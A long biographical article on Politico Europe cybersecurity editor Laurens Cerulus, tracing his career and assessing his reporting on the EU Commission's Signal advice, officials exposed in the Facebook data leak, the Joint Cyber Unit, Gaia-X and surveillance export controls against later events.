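# Laurens Cerulus: career and reporting at Politico Europe

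## Education, posts and conference appearances

Laurens Cerulus is a Belgian journalist who has covered technology policy and cybersecurity for Politico Europe, a news organisation based in Brussels. He joined as a web producer in April 2015, later moved into reporting, and became cybersecurity editor in March 2022. His stories include one on the messaging app Signal and the European Commission, the EU's executive body. He also worked on an investigation of Gaia-X, a project started by Germany and France to set common European standards for cloud services and data sharing.

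Politico Europe was new when Cerulus arrived. It launched in 2015, according to *Matt Kaminski*, the Milken Institute's profile of one of its founders. It also sells Politico Pro, a paid service that gives policy professionals some stories before they are open to everyone. Pro covered technology from early on. Roush (2018), in *Politico hires Kayali to cover tech in Europe*, described Morning Tech as a daily technology newsletter for Pro subscribers and noted that Laura Kayali, whom Politico Europe was then hiring, had contributed to it in the last months of 2015.

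Most public information about Cerulus's career comes from short personnel notices in the trade press and from conference profiles and programmes. These are good evidence for job titles but weaker evidence for other details, because they are usually based on what the journalist or the employer sends in. The Milken Institute, for example, warns readers that speakers supply their own biographies.

### Studies, EurActiv and freelance work

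Cerulus comes from Leuven and studied journalism at City University London. The fullest account of his education is Cybersec Forum's *Laurens Cerulus*, a profile from a 2018 cybersecurity conference, which also lists "a master's degrees in history and international politics". The ungrammatical wording could mean one degree or two, and the profile gives no dates or university for them. Ahmed (2022), in *Cerulus appointed cybersecurity editor at Politico Europe*, mentioned only an MA in international journalism from City. If both accounts are right, he holds at least two master's degrees.

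Before Politico, he worked at EurActiv as a reporter and community manager. Community managers usually run a publication's social media accounts and deal with its readers, but Cybersec Forum did not describe his duties. EurActiv, now spelled Euractiv, is a network of news outlets specialising in EU affairs. The Trust Project's *Euractiv Media Network* dates the network's founding to 1999 and says it covers policy "upstream of decisions", which in practice means following a law while officials, parties and interest groups are still arguing over it.

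The dates of Cerulus's job at EurActiv are undocumented, but his bylines give a rough idea. European Sources Online, an index of material on the EU, has 27 entries under his name, 19 from EurActiv and 8 from Politico (one Politico story appears twice). The earliest is a EurActiv story of 20 September 2013 about an online tool meant to get young people to vote in the 2014 European elections, and the last EurActiv entries date from 1 August 2014. The index may be incomplete, so he may well have written for EurActiv before and after those dates.

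Nearly all of this early work was about politics, and much of it was about that election. In October 2013 Cerulus reported on Joseph Daul succeeding Wilfried Martens as president of the European People's Party, the main centre-right party at EU level. In November he reported that Martin Schulz had no rival as the socialists' candidate for Commission president. For the following months, European Sources Online lists, among others, stories on Olli Rehn's bid to lead the liberals' campaign, a plan to raise turnout with a televised "presidential debate", and, after the vote, the contest between David Cameron's group and the liberals to be kingmakers in the new Parliament. Cerulus also covered youth unemployment, the church's response to the migrant deaths at Lampedusa, and the working conditions of interns.

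The last two entries, both dated 1 August 2014, are about technology. One covered a Spanish law and the worry that an EU-level "Google Tax" might follow. The other was an interview with Antonio Mugica, chief executive of Smartmatic, a London-based company that works on electronic and internet voting. According to the summary in European Sources Online's *e-Democracy entrepreneur* (2014), Mugica expected governments to go beyond online elections and adopt tools that let citizens engage with lawmakers every day. He called Estonia, which had used internet voting for about ten years, the most successful case he had seen.

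The interview shows that Cerulus was writing about technology and government before he joined Politico. The summary doesn't support reading it as an early sign of his later cybersecurity beat, because it covers Mugica's view of the market and doesn't address whether internet voting is safe. However, the same European Sources Online page links to an article in which security experts opposed the use of Estonia's system in European elections.

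Cybersec Forum's conference profile listed the BBC World Service, Deutsche Welle, The Independent, the Sunday Times, European Voice and Monocle among the other outlets for which Cerulus had "reported stories", which reads like freelance work. Ahmed, however, wrote that he had freelanced and had "also worked at the BBC", which suggests that the BBC was a separate job.

The same sentence had already appeared in *Politico Europe names Cerulus global cybersecurity correspondent* (Ahmed, 2021), so the 2022 notice adds no independent support. Cybersec Forum's version is older and more exact, and is safer to use. Cerulus may still have held a staff job at the BBC, but neither Ahmed nor the conference organisers gave a job title or date for one.

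### From web producer to correspondent

Cerulus started at Politico Europe in April 2015 as a web producer, working on multimedia coverage and data journalism. By October 2015 he was also writing bylined articles for the site, on subjects unrelated to cybersecurity.

Two of his articles, both about lobbying in Brussels, appeared on 14 October 2015. Cerulus wrote "Lobbyists in Brussels — The social network" alone and "The new EU power source: Energy-efficient lobbying" with James Panichi. The joint story described the strength of energy lobbying when important decisions on energy and climate were due in the EU and worldwide, according to European Sources Online's *The new EU power source* (2015). Judging only by its title, the solo piece may have mapped connections between lobbyists, which would suit someone hired partly for data journalism.

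Cerulus also wrote about Belgian politics. European Sources Online lists "The Flemish toast to Catalonia" from 2 October 2015 and "Belgium's Mr. Right" from 3 December. In January 2016 Cerulus returned to Flemish nationalism with a story about Bart De Wever, leader of the New Flemish Alliance (N-VA). De Wever had asked Hendrik Vuye, the party's parliamentary whip and a constitutional lawyer, to devise a strategy for winning greater autonomy for Flanders after the 2019 national elections. Other Belgian parties criticised the move, according to the summary in European Sources Online's *Flemish nationalists break cover on Belgium’s future* (2016).

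Two weeks before that story, Cerulus and Jan Cienski (2016) reported that the Commission would hold an "orientation debate" on 13 January about the rule of law in Poland, and that the European Parliament planned its own debate for 19 January. The main concern was the new Polish government's changes to the country's Constitutional Tribunal. Some commentators thought these resembled what Viktor Orbán's government had done in Hungary over the preceding years.

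It is unclear exactly when Cerulus moved from web producer to technology reporter. Ahmed lists the posts in order but without dates, starting with web producer, then reporter covering technology, cybersecurity, privacy and data protection, then senior policy reporter. The technology desk had its own editor in those years. Noelle Knox, who joined Politico Europe in the same month as Cerulus, was technology editor when she left in May 2017, according to *Tech editor Knox leaves Politico Europe* (Roush, 2017).

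By 2018 Cerulus had completed his move to cybersecurity reporting. That year, a Cybersec Forum profile said he "covers cybersecurity, privacy and data protection" and has "a passion for hacks, leaks and how technology is changing society". This is the earliest dated description of him as a cybersecurity journalist. The profile places him at the conference but does not connect him with a particular panel, so it is uncertain whether he spoke or moderated there.

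Between the 2018 profile and September 2021, he moved to his next post as senior policy reporter, focusing on cybersecurity and "geopolitics in tech". On 15 September 2021 Ahmed reported that he was now global cybersecurity correspondent, covering cybersecurity, supply chain security and critical infrastructure. Supply chain security concerns the risk that an attacker or a hostile government reaches its target through equipment or software from the target's suppliers. Critical infrastructure means the systems a society can't do without for long, such as power grids, hospitals and telecoms networks.

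The descriptions of Cerulus's beat changed more than his titles did. In 2018, two of its three parts were privacy and data protection, which concern how companies and authorities handle people's personal information. Three years later, the description had replaced both with the security of networks and of the firms and states that depend on them. Job descriptions in personnel notices are only rough guides, and Cerulus may have kept writing about privacy when it was relevant.

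### Cybersecurity editor

He held the correspondent's post for about six months. On 16 March 2022 Ahmed reported his promotion to cybersecurity editor.

The subject stayed the same, but an editor's work differs from a reporter's. A beat reporter finds stories, cultivates sources, obtains documents and writes under his own name. An editor works mostly on other people's stories. He chooses with the reporters which leads to follow, questions what they find, cuts and reorders their drafts, and shares responsibility for what the desk publishes. Some editors also keep reporting.

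Politico's *Michael B. Farrell*, an undated staff page, describes another holder of the title, the editor of Pro Cybersecurity, as "overseeing a team of reporters" who cover digital security and the politics and policy around it. Cerulus's post in Brussels was presumably similar, but Ahmed did not say how many reporters he would oversee or who they were. The promotion makes his work harder to assess, because bylines show fairly well what a reporter has done but rarely show an editor's part in a story.

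Within five weeks Cerulus had a second title. He was listed as "cybersecurity editor & deputy technology editor" among the participants in Politico's AI & Tech Summit, held in Brussels and online on 21 April 2022. The list appeared on Qwoted, a service that puts reporters in touch with experts. No announcement of the deputy post has turned up. On 17 March, a day after the notice of Cerulus's promotion, Ahmed (2022), in *Politico Europe hires White as tech and competition editor*, reported that Aoife White would arrive in April to manage a team of reporters on EU technology and competition. White had worked for Bloomberg for more than 11 years and had been an antitrust reporter there in Brussels. Cerulus probably ran cybersecurity and acted as White's deputy for technology, though neither document connects the two posts.

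The summit list also gives the best picture of the technology team at the time. Cerulus was one of nine Politico journalists who moderated. Five of the others had technology in their titles: Mark Scott, the chief technology correspondent, and the reporters Clothilde Goujard, Pieter Haeck, Vincent Manancourt and Samuel Stolton. The other three were Leonie Cater, who covered sustainability; Carlo Martuscelli, who covered health care; and Nick Vinocur, the editor of Politico Pro. The main topic of the day was the EU's plan to regulate artificial intelligence, followed closely by data protection and the rules for online platforms. Google, IBM and Workday were the presenting partners, and employees of Google and IBM were among the speakers.

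Cerulus's own session was an hour-long online roundtable on cybersecurity, which began at one in the afternoon. Swapcard's *Roundtable discussion*, the event app's page for the session, names him as moderator and lists four speakers:

- David van Weel, NATO's assistant secretary general for emerging security challenges
- Miguel Gonzalez-Sancho, head of the unit for cybersecurity technology and capacity building in DG CONNECT, the Commission department for digital policy
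- Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament from the liberal Renew Europe group
- Kris Lovejoy, global security and resilience leader at Kyndryl, an IT services company

The session was almost certainly part of the summit, since van Weel, Groothuis and Cerulus are all on the summit's list for the same day. The guests came from a military alliance, the EU's executive, its parliament and the industry. Swapcard gives Cerulus the double title as moderator but lists him among the attendees only as "Cybersecurity Editor". The app may have taken the shorter title from his registration, so it isn't evidence that he had lost or refused the deputy post.

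### Later posts and present role

The last dated source that confirms Cerulus's title is from April 2022. No source shows whether or when he later became technology editor, or what his role is now, but sources from the following years narrow the possibilities a little.

White was still in charge of technology in April 2023, when the Qwoted list for that month's summit gave her title as "Tech Editor". If Cerulus was promoted to the same post, it was most likely later, unless the two shared it. He is not on the list. Scott, Goujard and Haeck are, along with two technology reporters who had not been among the 2022 moderators, Mathieu Pollet and Gian Volpicelli. The list also includes a cybersecurity reporter, Antoaneta Roussinova-Lonardi, a title nobody had on the 2022 list. A cybersecurity editor would be the obvious person to oversee her work, but the list doesn't show who reported to whom.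 It is also not a staff directory, so Cerulus's absence doesn't indicate that he had left Politico or changed jobs.

The April 2024 list is even less helpful. Qwoted lists eight speakers for that summit, including Margrethe Vestager, then an executive vice president of the Commission, but no Politico journalists.

Politico added a layer of management above its regional technology desks. In an internal memo that Talking Biz News published, the global managing editor, Sudeep Reddy, named Steve Heuser as Politico's first global technology editor. Heuser was to work with technology teams "on both continents" and collaborate more closely with Jamil Anderlini and the European policy staff. Reddy mentioned several editors on the American side who handled technology but nobody on the European technology desk, so Cerulus's position under the new arrangement is unclear from the memo.

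The most recent account of how Politico organises this coverage dates from 16 September 2026, when the company launched Decoded, a global technology policy initiative that draws on nearly 50 journalists in cities including Washington, Sacramento, London and Brussels. Roush (2026), in *Politico launches Decoded, a tech policy coverage initiative*, reported that Christopher Cadelago would be executive editor for global technology and California, and would work with two partners, Laura Greenhalgh in Brussels and Emma Anderson in California. Greenhalgh is the only Brussels editor with a documented part in running the initiative, although Roush did not give her exact title. The announcement does not mention Cerulus, but it names only nine people: the editor in chief, these three editors, and five others who write or edit the new daily newsletter. He could be one of the about 40 journalists it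 does not name.

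## Reporting on the security of EU institutions

In February 2020 Cerulus reported that the European Commission had advised its staff to use Signal, a free encrypted messaging app. This is the best documented of his stories on EU institutions' security. TechBeacon's article *EU switches to Signal* credited him with the story and gave its headline as "EU Commission to staff: Switch to Signal".

### What the Commission told its staff

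The story was based on a notice posted on the Commission's internal message boards in early February. It told staff that Signal "has been selected as the recommended application for public instant messaging".

"Public" here could refer to apps that anyone can download or to conversations with the public. Interoperable Europe's *European Commission to use open source messaging service Signal* (2020), published on the Commission's own domain, said that staff would use Signal to communicate with people outside the organisation.

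According to Sophos' *Switch to Signal for encrypted messaging, EC tells staff*, an official told Politico that staff already had to use encrypted email for sensitive but unclassified information. Classified information had separate security rules. The notice therefore covered less sensitive communication, mostly everyday messages between officials and outside contacts such as diplomats, lobbyists or journalists.

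For those messages, Signal was a clear improvement on SMS and ordinary email, which leave readable copies on servers. Signal uses end-to-end encryption, so only the sender and the recipient can read a message. The sender's phone scrambles the message, Signal's servers pass on the scrambled version, and the recipient's phone turns it back into text. Users' own devices create and store the keys, and the servers have no copy, so a hacker who broke into the servers still couldn't read the messages.

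An impostor could still pose as the recipient and supply a different key. Interoperable Europe noted that two users can guard against this by comparing key fingerprints (short codes that identify their keys) or scanning each other's QR codes.

The notice did not mention WhatsApp, which EU officials often used for informal coordination and which also has end-to-end encryption. Bart Preneel, a cryptographer at the University of Leuven, told Politico that Signal's advantage was its open-source code, because "you can check what's happening under the hood". Sophos said that Signal, unlike WhatsApp, did not store metadata about messages or back them up to the cloud.

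The press linked the advice to earlier breaches. PhoneArena's *EC staff required to use end-to-end encryption messaging app Signal for texting* reported that Area 1 Security told the EU in December 2018 that thousands of confidential diplomatic exchanges had leaked, and that hackers had allegedly stolen diplomatic information in 2017. Interoperable Europe also wrote that the interest in Signal followed several privacy incidents at the European institutions. The breaches are a plausible motive, but the quoted part of the notice gives no reason for choosing Signal. Signal may not have prevented either theft, since the advice did not change the EU's internal systems.

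### How other outlets took up the story

Some of the coverage misreported the recommendation as an order or said it applied to internal communications. PhoneArena put "required" in its headline, although its article correctly described Signal as the recommended app for contact with outsiders. Cult of Mac's *Signal is the European Commission’s encrypted messaging app of choice* said staff "must" start using Signal for internal communications, and SlashGear's *EU Recommends Signal Messaging App To Staff For Privacy* (2020) also described the app as a tool for communication among staff. Politico's wording may have contributed to the confusion, since its headline was blunter than the notice and Cerulus called the notice an "instruction".

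Fanta followed up for the German news site netzpolitik.org in *EU diplomats to use mystery app for secure messaging*, asking whether the advice also applied to the EU's diplomats. A spokeswoman for the European External Action Service, the EU's foreign service, replied that it had not told staff to use Signal and had been rolling out its own messaging tool since September 2019. Diplomats were to use that tool for sensitive information and for classified information up to "EU-Restricted". The service refused to describe the app's security features, so outsiders could not judge whether it was safer than Signal.

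Euractiv said the Commission's use of Signal was for communications "outside of critical or sensitive exchanges", according to *European Commission puts emphasis on encryption*, a summary by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

TechBeacon and Sophos both saw irony in the story, because governments were adopting strong encryption while trying to keep the public from using it. But Sophos's main example was American, so it doesn't show that the Commission was being inconsistent. In June 2019, senior Trump administration officials had met to discuss whether to seek a ban on encryption that the authorities could not break, but they did not agree.

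### Signal and the Commission in 2026

Officials used Signal more widely than the Commission had recommended. In *Politicians to Ditch Signal for Homegrown Apps*, Uren (2026) recalled the 2020 advice and argued that Signal had since become "good enough" for almost everything because it was easy to use and already on people's phones. The EU's diplomatic service advised staff to keep Signal chats to informal matters like arranging meetings. But in 2024 Emmanuel Macron used Signal to tell the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, about his concerns over a trade deal.

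In spring 2026 the Commission told its most senior officials, mainly heads of department and their deputies, to close a Signal group they used for internal communication, according to heise online's *EU Commission bans top officials from using Signal groups*, which drew on a Politico report. The Commission had learned of the group only the month before and considered the risk too high, though there was no evidence that anyone had intercepted its messages. Politico published its report on 1 April, according to an EUobserver newsletter that Schrijvers (2026) reposted on a blog as *WORLD WORLDWIDE EUROPE Eu*.

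There is no basis for crediting Cerulus with Politico's report on the shutdown of a Signal group chat used by top EU officials. Politico interviewed Sven Herpig, a cybersecurity expert at the think tank Interface, for the story. Herpig acknowledged the interview in *Top EU officials’ Signal group chat shut down over hacking fears* without naming a reporter, and heise online credited only Politico.

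Several attacks had made the Commission nervous. In January, intruders had broken into the system that manages its staff's mobile devices and accessed names and mobile numbers. The Commission was also investigating an attack on its websites that had probably involved data theft. Phishers had also tried to trick members of commissioners' cabinets (their teams of close advisers) into revealing their Signal PINs, which would have let the phishers take over their accounts.

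None of this required breaking Signal's encryption. In another common attack, which Uren described, the hacker exploits the feature that lets people use one Signal account on several devices. The victim scans a code that looks like an invitation to a group but links the hacker's device to the account. From then on, the hacker receives the messages as the victim does.

Uren noted that the most prolific of these campaigns had been attributed to Russian intelligence services. In April 2026, an official in Berlin said Germany suspected Russia of a phishing campaign on Signal against top German decision makers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Germany Suspects Russia Behind Cyberattack on Top Officials* (2026).

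In August, the Interinstitutional Cybersecurity Board, which checks that EU institutions follow the bloc's cybersecurity rules, acknowledged for the first time that state-sponsored hackers had tried to get into EU officials' Signal and WhatsApp accounts. The board made the admission in a confidential presentation, according to Euronews' *State actors tried to hack EU officials' messaging apps, cybersecurity body warns* (2026), which credited Politico with reporting it first.

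By then governments were looking for replacements. Germany, France, Belgium and Poland were developing or adopting their own messaging apps on Matrix, an open standard that lets each government run its own servers and check who joins. Besides security, Uren cited record-keeping rules and digital sovereignty, Europe's ability to control the technology it relies on.

The Commission has made a similar move. Kitson (2026) reported in *European Commission introduces sovereign messaging app* that by November 2026 the Commission had connected 40,000 users to Element, a Matrix-based chat app, as a backup to Microsoft Teams. The rollout took almost a year, so it probably began before the order to close the Signal group.

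Uren doubted that the new apps would be as safe as governments hoped. New software brings new flaws, and record-keeping gives attackers more to target. The apps are also meant for conversations within government, at least at first, but politicians and senior officials constantly need to reach people outside it. Uren therefore expected them to keep using Signal for outside contacts, the purpose for which the Commission recommended it in 2020.

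### EU officials in Facebook's leaked data

Cerulus appears to have written the two 2021 stories, the first with Vincent Manancourt, but the outlets that summarised them credited Politico without naming reporters.

Manancourt had worked for Politico in Brussels since December 2019 and focused on how the EU enforced the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main privacy law, according to *Manancourt to lead UK tech coverage for Politico* (Roush, 2023). A story about officials' personal data suited both reporters' beats. Manancourt moved to London in 2023 and later left journalism for Milltown Partners, a policy and communications firm. Roush wrote in *Tech reporter Manancourt joins policy and comms firm* that Manancourt's 2021 reporting on data security at Amazon had contributed to a €746 million fine for the company. Like Cerulus, he has a master's in international journalism from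 City University London.

On 3 April 2021, someone posted records of 533 million Facebook users to a hacking forum as a free download. CIRCL, a computer security response centre in Luxembourg, found that every record contained a phone number, a Facebook ID and a first and last name. Some also included a location, workplace, marital status or date of birth. Bertuzzi reported in *Meta Sanctioned With €265m Over Data Scraping Practices* that about 86 million of the people affected were in the EU.

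Politico identified senior officials in the leaked Facebook data, which was already public and searchable by other journalists. The officials included Didier Reynders, the European commissioner for justice; Ulrich Kelber, Germany's federal data protection commissioner; and Xavier Bettel, Luxembourg's prime minister, according to IAPP's *The latest developments on the Facebook data breach*. There is no record of how the reporters confirmed that the entries were genuine.

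The leaked phone numbers were the main danger for officials. CIRCL warned that criminals could use the data for phishing by text message or phone call, and that many services use phone numbers to reset passwords. It advised people not to link a work phone to personal accounts. Five years later, phishers were targeting EU officials' messaging accounts, but there is no evidence that they used numbers from this leak.

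Reynders contacted Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the lead privacy regulator for Facebook in the EU. Business Post reported in *EU officials and DPC staff details leaked in Facebook data breach* that the leaked data also included details of some of the regulator's staff.

Facebook maintained that nobody had hacked its systems. It believed that outsiders had scraped the data (collected it automatically from the site) by abusing a feature that finds a user's phone contacts on Facebook. The company had changed the feature in 2019.

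The dates mattered legally because the GDPR took effect only in May 2018. Facebook had not reported an earlier round of scraping as a GDPR breach, since the scraping predated the law. In its *DPC statement, re* (2021), issued on 6 April, the Data Protection Commission replied that the new dataset seemed to combine those older records with others that might be more recent. It also complained that Facebook had not contacted it about the leak.

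On 14 April the Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry into Facebook's search and contact-import tools, covering the period from 25 May 2018 to September 2019. It concluded that Meta, Facebook's parent company, had broken the GDPR's requirement to build data protection into its products by design and by default. It fined Meta €265 million and ordered the company to change its practices (Data Protection Commission, 2022).

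The regulator traced the inquiry to media reports about the discovery of the dataset. It was referring to the coverage in general, so the fine can't be attributed to Politico's story about officials.

Meta challenged the €265 million fine in the Irish courts and asked them to wait for an EU ruling in a related case about WhatsApp, which it also owns. A High Court judge agreed, but in March 2025 the Court of Appeal overturned that decision and ruled that the case must proceed (*Meta challenge over €265m fines must go ahead, Court of Appeal rules*, The Irish Times, 2025). On 10 February 2026, the European Court of Justice ruled in the related case that WhatsApp could contest a separate €225 million fine (*WhatsApp wins right to challenge €225m Irish privacy fine*, The Irish Times, 2026). No final judgment on the €265 million fine has been found.

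### The Joint Cyber Unit

In June 2021 Politico reported on a draft plan for a Joint Cyber Unit, which would help EU countries under cyberattack, including with rapid response teams. At the time most member states dealt with cyber crises alone. The CyberWire, a cybersecurity news service, cited Politico in reporting that the unit was expected to start at the end of 2022.

The idea predated the draft, as a 2021 document from the Council of the European Union refers to a policy discussion of the unit at a crisis exercise in 2020. The document also refers to an existing defence project on cyber rapid response teams, which Lithuania coordinated. Politico added an early look at the Commission's timetable. A draft is good evidence of what officials intend, but not of whether governments will supply the staff and money.

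The Commission proposed to build the unit in four steps. It wanted an assessment of the EU's existing capabilities by the end of 2021, and national crisis plans and joint exercises by 30 June 2022. In the third step, the unit would start operating by mobilising the rapid reaction teams, which fits the start date Politico reported.

No official account of what happened to the Joint Cyber Unit has turned up, and there is no sign that it opened on schedule. When the EU later launched a €36 million scheme for responding to cyber incidents, *EU's cyber incident response scheme launches*, an article in The Stack, asked whether this was "the closest we're getting to a Joint Cyber Unit".

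On 6 June 2025, EU ministers updated the bloc's rules for coordination by approving the Council of the European Union's *Council Recommendation on an EU blueprint for cyber crisis management* (2025). It replaced a 2017 plan that member states had never formally adopted, according to the Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *The Council of the European Union has adopted a new Cybersecurity Blueprint*. Two networks already linked member states by then, one for their technical response teams and another, EU-CyCLONe, for managing crises.

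The EU first tested the new blueprint on 10 and 11 June 2026, in an exercise that simulated attacks on railways and ports. More than 5,000 cybersecurity experts took part, according to FDD (2026), an American think tank.

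## Reporting on Europe's dependence on foreign technology

On 26 October 2021 Politico published *Inside Gaia-X* (Goujard and Cerulus, 2021), an investigation by Cerulus, then its global cybersecurity correspondent, and the technology reporter Clothilde Goujard. It described a project in trouble only sixteen months after ministers had unveiled it. Several trade publications summarised the findings, which can now be checked against later events at Gaia-X. No source describes how the two reporters divided the work.

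### What Gaia-X was meant to do

Cloud customers rent storage and computing power in another company's data centres, and in Europe that company is usually American. In 2021 the big US technology companies had 69 percent of the European cloud market, according to Techzine's *Infighting threatens the future of Europe's Gaia-X Project*. Deutsche Telekom, the largest European provider, had 2 percent.

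This worried governments partly because European companies were losing a growing industry, and partly because of American law. The CLOUD Act, passed in 2018, lets US authorities with a warrant or similar order demand any data an American provider controls, even if it is stored abroad. A US court could therefore order an American company to hand over records it keeps in Frankfurt for a German hospital.

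German economy minister Peter Altmaier and his French counterpart, Bruno Le Maire, presented Gaia-X as a response in June 2020. Altmaier said it would help Europeans "assert ourselves in the world". That September, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen promised to build a European cloud "based on Gaia-X", according to Urgent Communications' *Cloud burst*.

Gaia-X's actual design was more modest. It was to set common standards so that customers could combine services from different providers and move their data between them. Francesca Musiani, a research director at the French research centre CNRS, described it as a network of separate providers linked by open standards. She explained in *Gaia-X* (2025) that providers also had to guarantee that foreign laws reaching beyond their own borders would not compromise European data. The project also aimed to create "data spaces", where companies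 in one industry share data under agreed rules. The best-known example is Catena-X, for carmakers and their suppliers.

People expected different things from Gaia-X. *Gaia-X is a distraction which should be abandoned*, a post on Bert Hubert's blog, pointed out that neither the EU nor Gaia-X claimed to be building Europe's answer to Amazon Web Services, and that Gaia-X was not an EU project. That is fair to the association, a non-profit registered in Belgium, but less convincing as a defence of the politicians, since von der Leyen had explicitly promised a European cloud.

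### What the investigation found

Goujard and Cerulus spoke to more than a dozen industry and government officials involved in Gaia-X. One industry official called the project a "mess". According to Techzine's summary, the officials described infighting between corporate members, disagreement over the project's aims and bureaucracy that delayed decisions.

The data-centre news site DCD reported that a French board member had taken control of communications with governments away from the chief executive, Francesco Bonfiglio, and that members had long failed to agree on ground rules for data storage. An unnamed member said there was often a "massive gap" between those who wanted minimal rules and those who wanted strong principles on data sovereignty.

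That gap explains much of the infighting. Amazon, Microsoft and Google were also members. They could qualify under minimal rules, as almost any provider could, but strict rules on foreign law could shut them out of the most sensitive work. Some of the officials said Microsoft was playing an active role inside the project, according to TelcoTitans' *DT backed Gaia-X project rocked by report of infighting*.

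Yann Lechelle, chief executive of the French cloud provider Scaleway, said Gaia-X was unlikely to achieve its "pure intent". Frank Karlitschek, founder of the German software company Nextcloud, thought too many parties were involved. Their account isn't necessarily wrong, but both ran companies that compete with the American tech giants, so they had a commercial reason to want stricter rules.

Bonfiglio's reply is probably the best evidence in the story, because he had good reason to defend the project. He told Politico that the organisation was "possibly not designed to manage such growth". By DCD's count, it had grown from around a dozen members to more than 320.

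The findings on slow decisions and divided aims were therefore well supported when the story appeared. The claim about the French board member is harder to assess, since it isn't clear from the summaries who made it or whether the board member responded. The strongest claim was in the headline, which described chaos and infighting as "killing" the project. The officials had described a project that was struggling to get started, which left open whether it would recover.

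Michiel Steltman, director of the Dutch digital infrastructure foundation DINL, objected to where the coverage put the blame. He told the Dutch trade magazine Computable that many of Gaia-X's problems came from the EU, which wanted "digital sovereignty" but had not made clear what that meant. His explanation is consistent with the infighting, since an association is likely to argue about a goal that its political sponsors can't define.

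### What happened to Gaia-X afterwards

Around the time of the story, Lechelle told DCD that Scaleway would not renew its membership because disputes were sidetracking the association and "reinforcing the status quo". Scaleway would instead spend its time and money on its own multi-cloud products. *The struggle for digital sovereignty (II)* describes Scaleway as a founding member and Europe's third-largest cloud provider. It reports that Scaleway left in November 2021 and Nextcloud in 2025.

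Both critics whom Politico quoted by name eventually withdrew their companies from the association. Their departures show that their complaints were serious but don't independently confirm them, because the same people had complained and left. There is no sign that the article caused Scaleway's exit, which Lechelle attributed to the state of the association.

Later press coverage adds less new information than its volume suggests. ITPro's *Gaia-X*, for example, described a project hampered by slow decisions and infighting, and supported this account with the same "mess" quotation from Politico's source.

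Bonfiglio gave a more useful account later, after he had left his post, in an interview with the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation. The interview, *Why Europe's cloud ambitions have failed*, is undated but probably dates from late 2024, because it refers to Mario Draghi's competitiveness report and an incoming Commission.

Bonfiglio said members had never shared a clear idea of the project's scope. Some wanted a European "hyperscaler", a cloud company on the scale of Amazon or Microsoft. Others wanted an organisation to lobby for restrictions on US companies, or a standards body with compulsory rules. This account, from the man who ran the association at the time, closely matches the disagreement over aims that Goujard and Cerulus had reported.

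He defended admitting American companies, which he said competition rules required. He thought the mistake was letting "external and internal lobbies" weaken the requirements. He also agreed with Steltman that the Commission had never properly defined digital sovereignty. If he were starting again, he would have a think tank write the standard and a company build and sell services.

As a former chief executive, Bonfiglio has an interest in blaming lobbyists and politicians, so his explanation of the failure deserves more caution than his description of the disagreement. He said European providers' market share had fallen from 26 to 10 percent between 2017 and 2020. Most of that decline came before Gaia-X had done anything, so the figures show how large the problem was when the project began but can't show that Gaia-X made it worse.

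*European ambitions captured by American clouds* (2026), an article in the journal *Information, Communication & Society*, starts from the paradox that Gaia-X was meant to challenge the dominant American providers but took them in as participants. It argues that contact with those providers led Gaia-X to change its approach and develop a hybrid form of governance. According to the article, Gaia-X still pursues digital sovereignty, but in a broad sense, by building compliance with rules into the technology.

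Musiani was blunter, calling the project "fragile" in 2025 because of tensions in its governance, immature technology and a lack of strategic alignment among the European participants. The article accompanying her interview cited the health sector, where the variety of participants and national approaches had slowed coordination. The Politico story had reported much the same complaint four years earlier.

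However, Gaia-X continued. All About Industries' *Gaia-X Lives* argues that it has made progress, citing more than 14 industry working groups in Germany and over 180 use cases across Europe, including tools for tracking carbon footprints through supply chains. The use-case figure is uncertain, because the introduction to Musiani's interview also gives more than 180 but calls them data spaces, which are much larger than single use cases. Neither count measures how many companies use the systems regularly.

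In November 2025 the Gaia-X association also presented version 3.0 of its Trust Framework, the rules that providers' services have to meet, according to its press review (Gaia-X, 2025). Earlier that year CISPE, an association of European cloud providers, had promised to adapt about 3,000 services to the Gaia-X requirements by November. If it kept that promise, customers would at last have a sizeable catalogue to choose from.

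Ulrich Ahle, who now runs Gaia-X, told the Italian business newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore that the project was moving from pilots to "true operational deployment". Seven years after the project started, the newspaper wrote that Gaia-X had a solid regulatory framework but had yet to prove there was market demand for it.

That seems about right, which makes the 2021 investigation more accurate than its headline. Goujard and Cerulus correctly reported that Gaia-X's members could not agree on its purpose. The infighting slowed the project and probably narrowed it, but it survived in a smaller form, working mostly on standards and data sharing. The promised European alternative to American cloud providers has not appeared.

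In June 2026 the Commission proposed a legislative package on technological sovereignty that would sort cloud services into tiers and make it hard for US companies to handle the most sensitive work, according to Heiber (2026) of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which opposes the plan. Bonfiglio had complained that Gaia-X could not become a mandatory standard because it was only an association, a limit that would not apply to a law.

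Since 2021, the worry about American access to European data has also widened to include American power to cut Europeans off from American technology. *Should the EU's tech sovereignty package make Europe richer or safer?* (Meyers, 2026) opens with a US order that barred the AI company Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its most advanced models.

### Export controls, Open RAN and chips

A year before the Gaia-X investigation, Cerulus covered a dispute over technology exported from Europe. His story of 15 October 2020, "Europe to crack down on surveillance software exports", described new controls on "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military or repressive uses. The yearbook of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, cites the story in a footnote.

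In 2016, the European Commission proposed extending the EU's dual-use export controls to surveillance technology, so that companies would need permission to sell it to certain buyers abroad. The European Parliament adopted its position in January 2018, but national governments didn't settle theirs until June 2019. European Business Review reported that Germany was said to be holding them back. Germany accounted for an estimated 50 to 60 percent of the EU's dual-use exports, and there were rumours that it was resisting for commercial reasons.

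Negotiators reached a deal on 9 November 2020, less than four weeks after Cerulus's story, bearing out his headline at least in form. SecurityWeek quoted a supporter who promised that authoritarian regimes would no longer be able to obtain European surveillance tools in secret.

Campaigners were less impressed. Human Rights Watch's *EU robustly carry out new surveillance tech rules* (2021) called the improvements fragile and said that only rigorous enforcement would keep the technology away from abusive governments. This is difficult partly because the same tool, such as deep packet inspection, which examines the contents of internet traffic, can protect a network or spy on its users. The new law included a "catch-all" control, which can require a licence even for products not on the official list, but the Commission did not publish guidelines for exporters on how to apply it until October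 2024, as SIPRI later noted.

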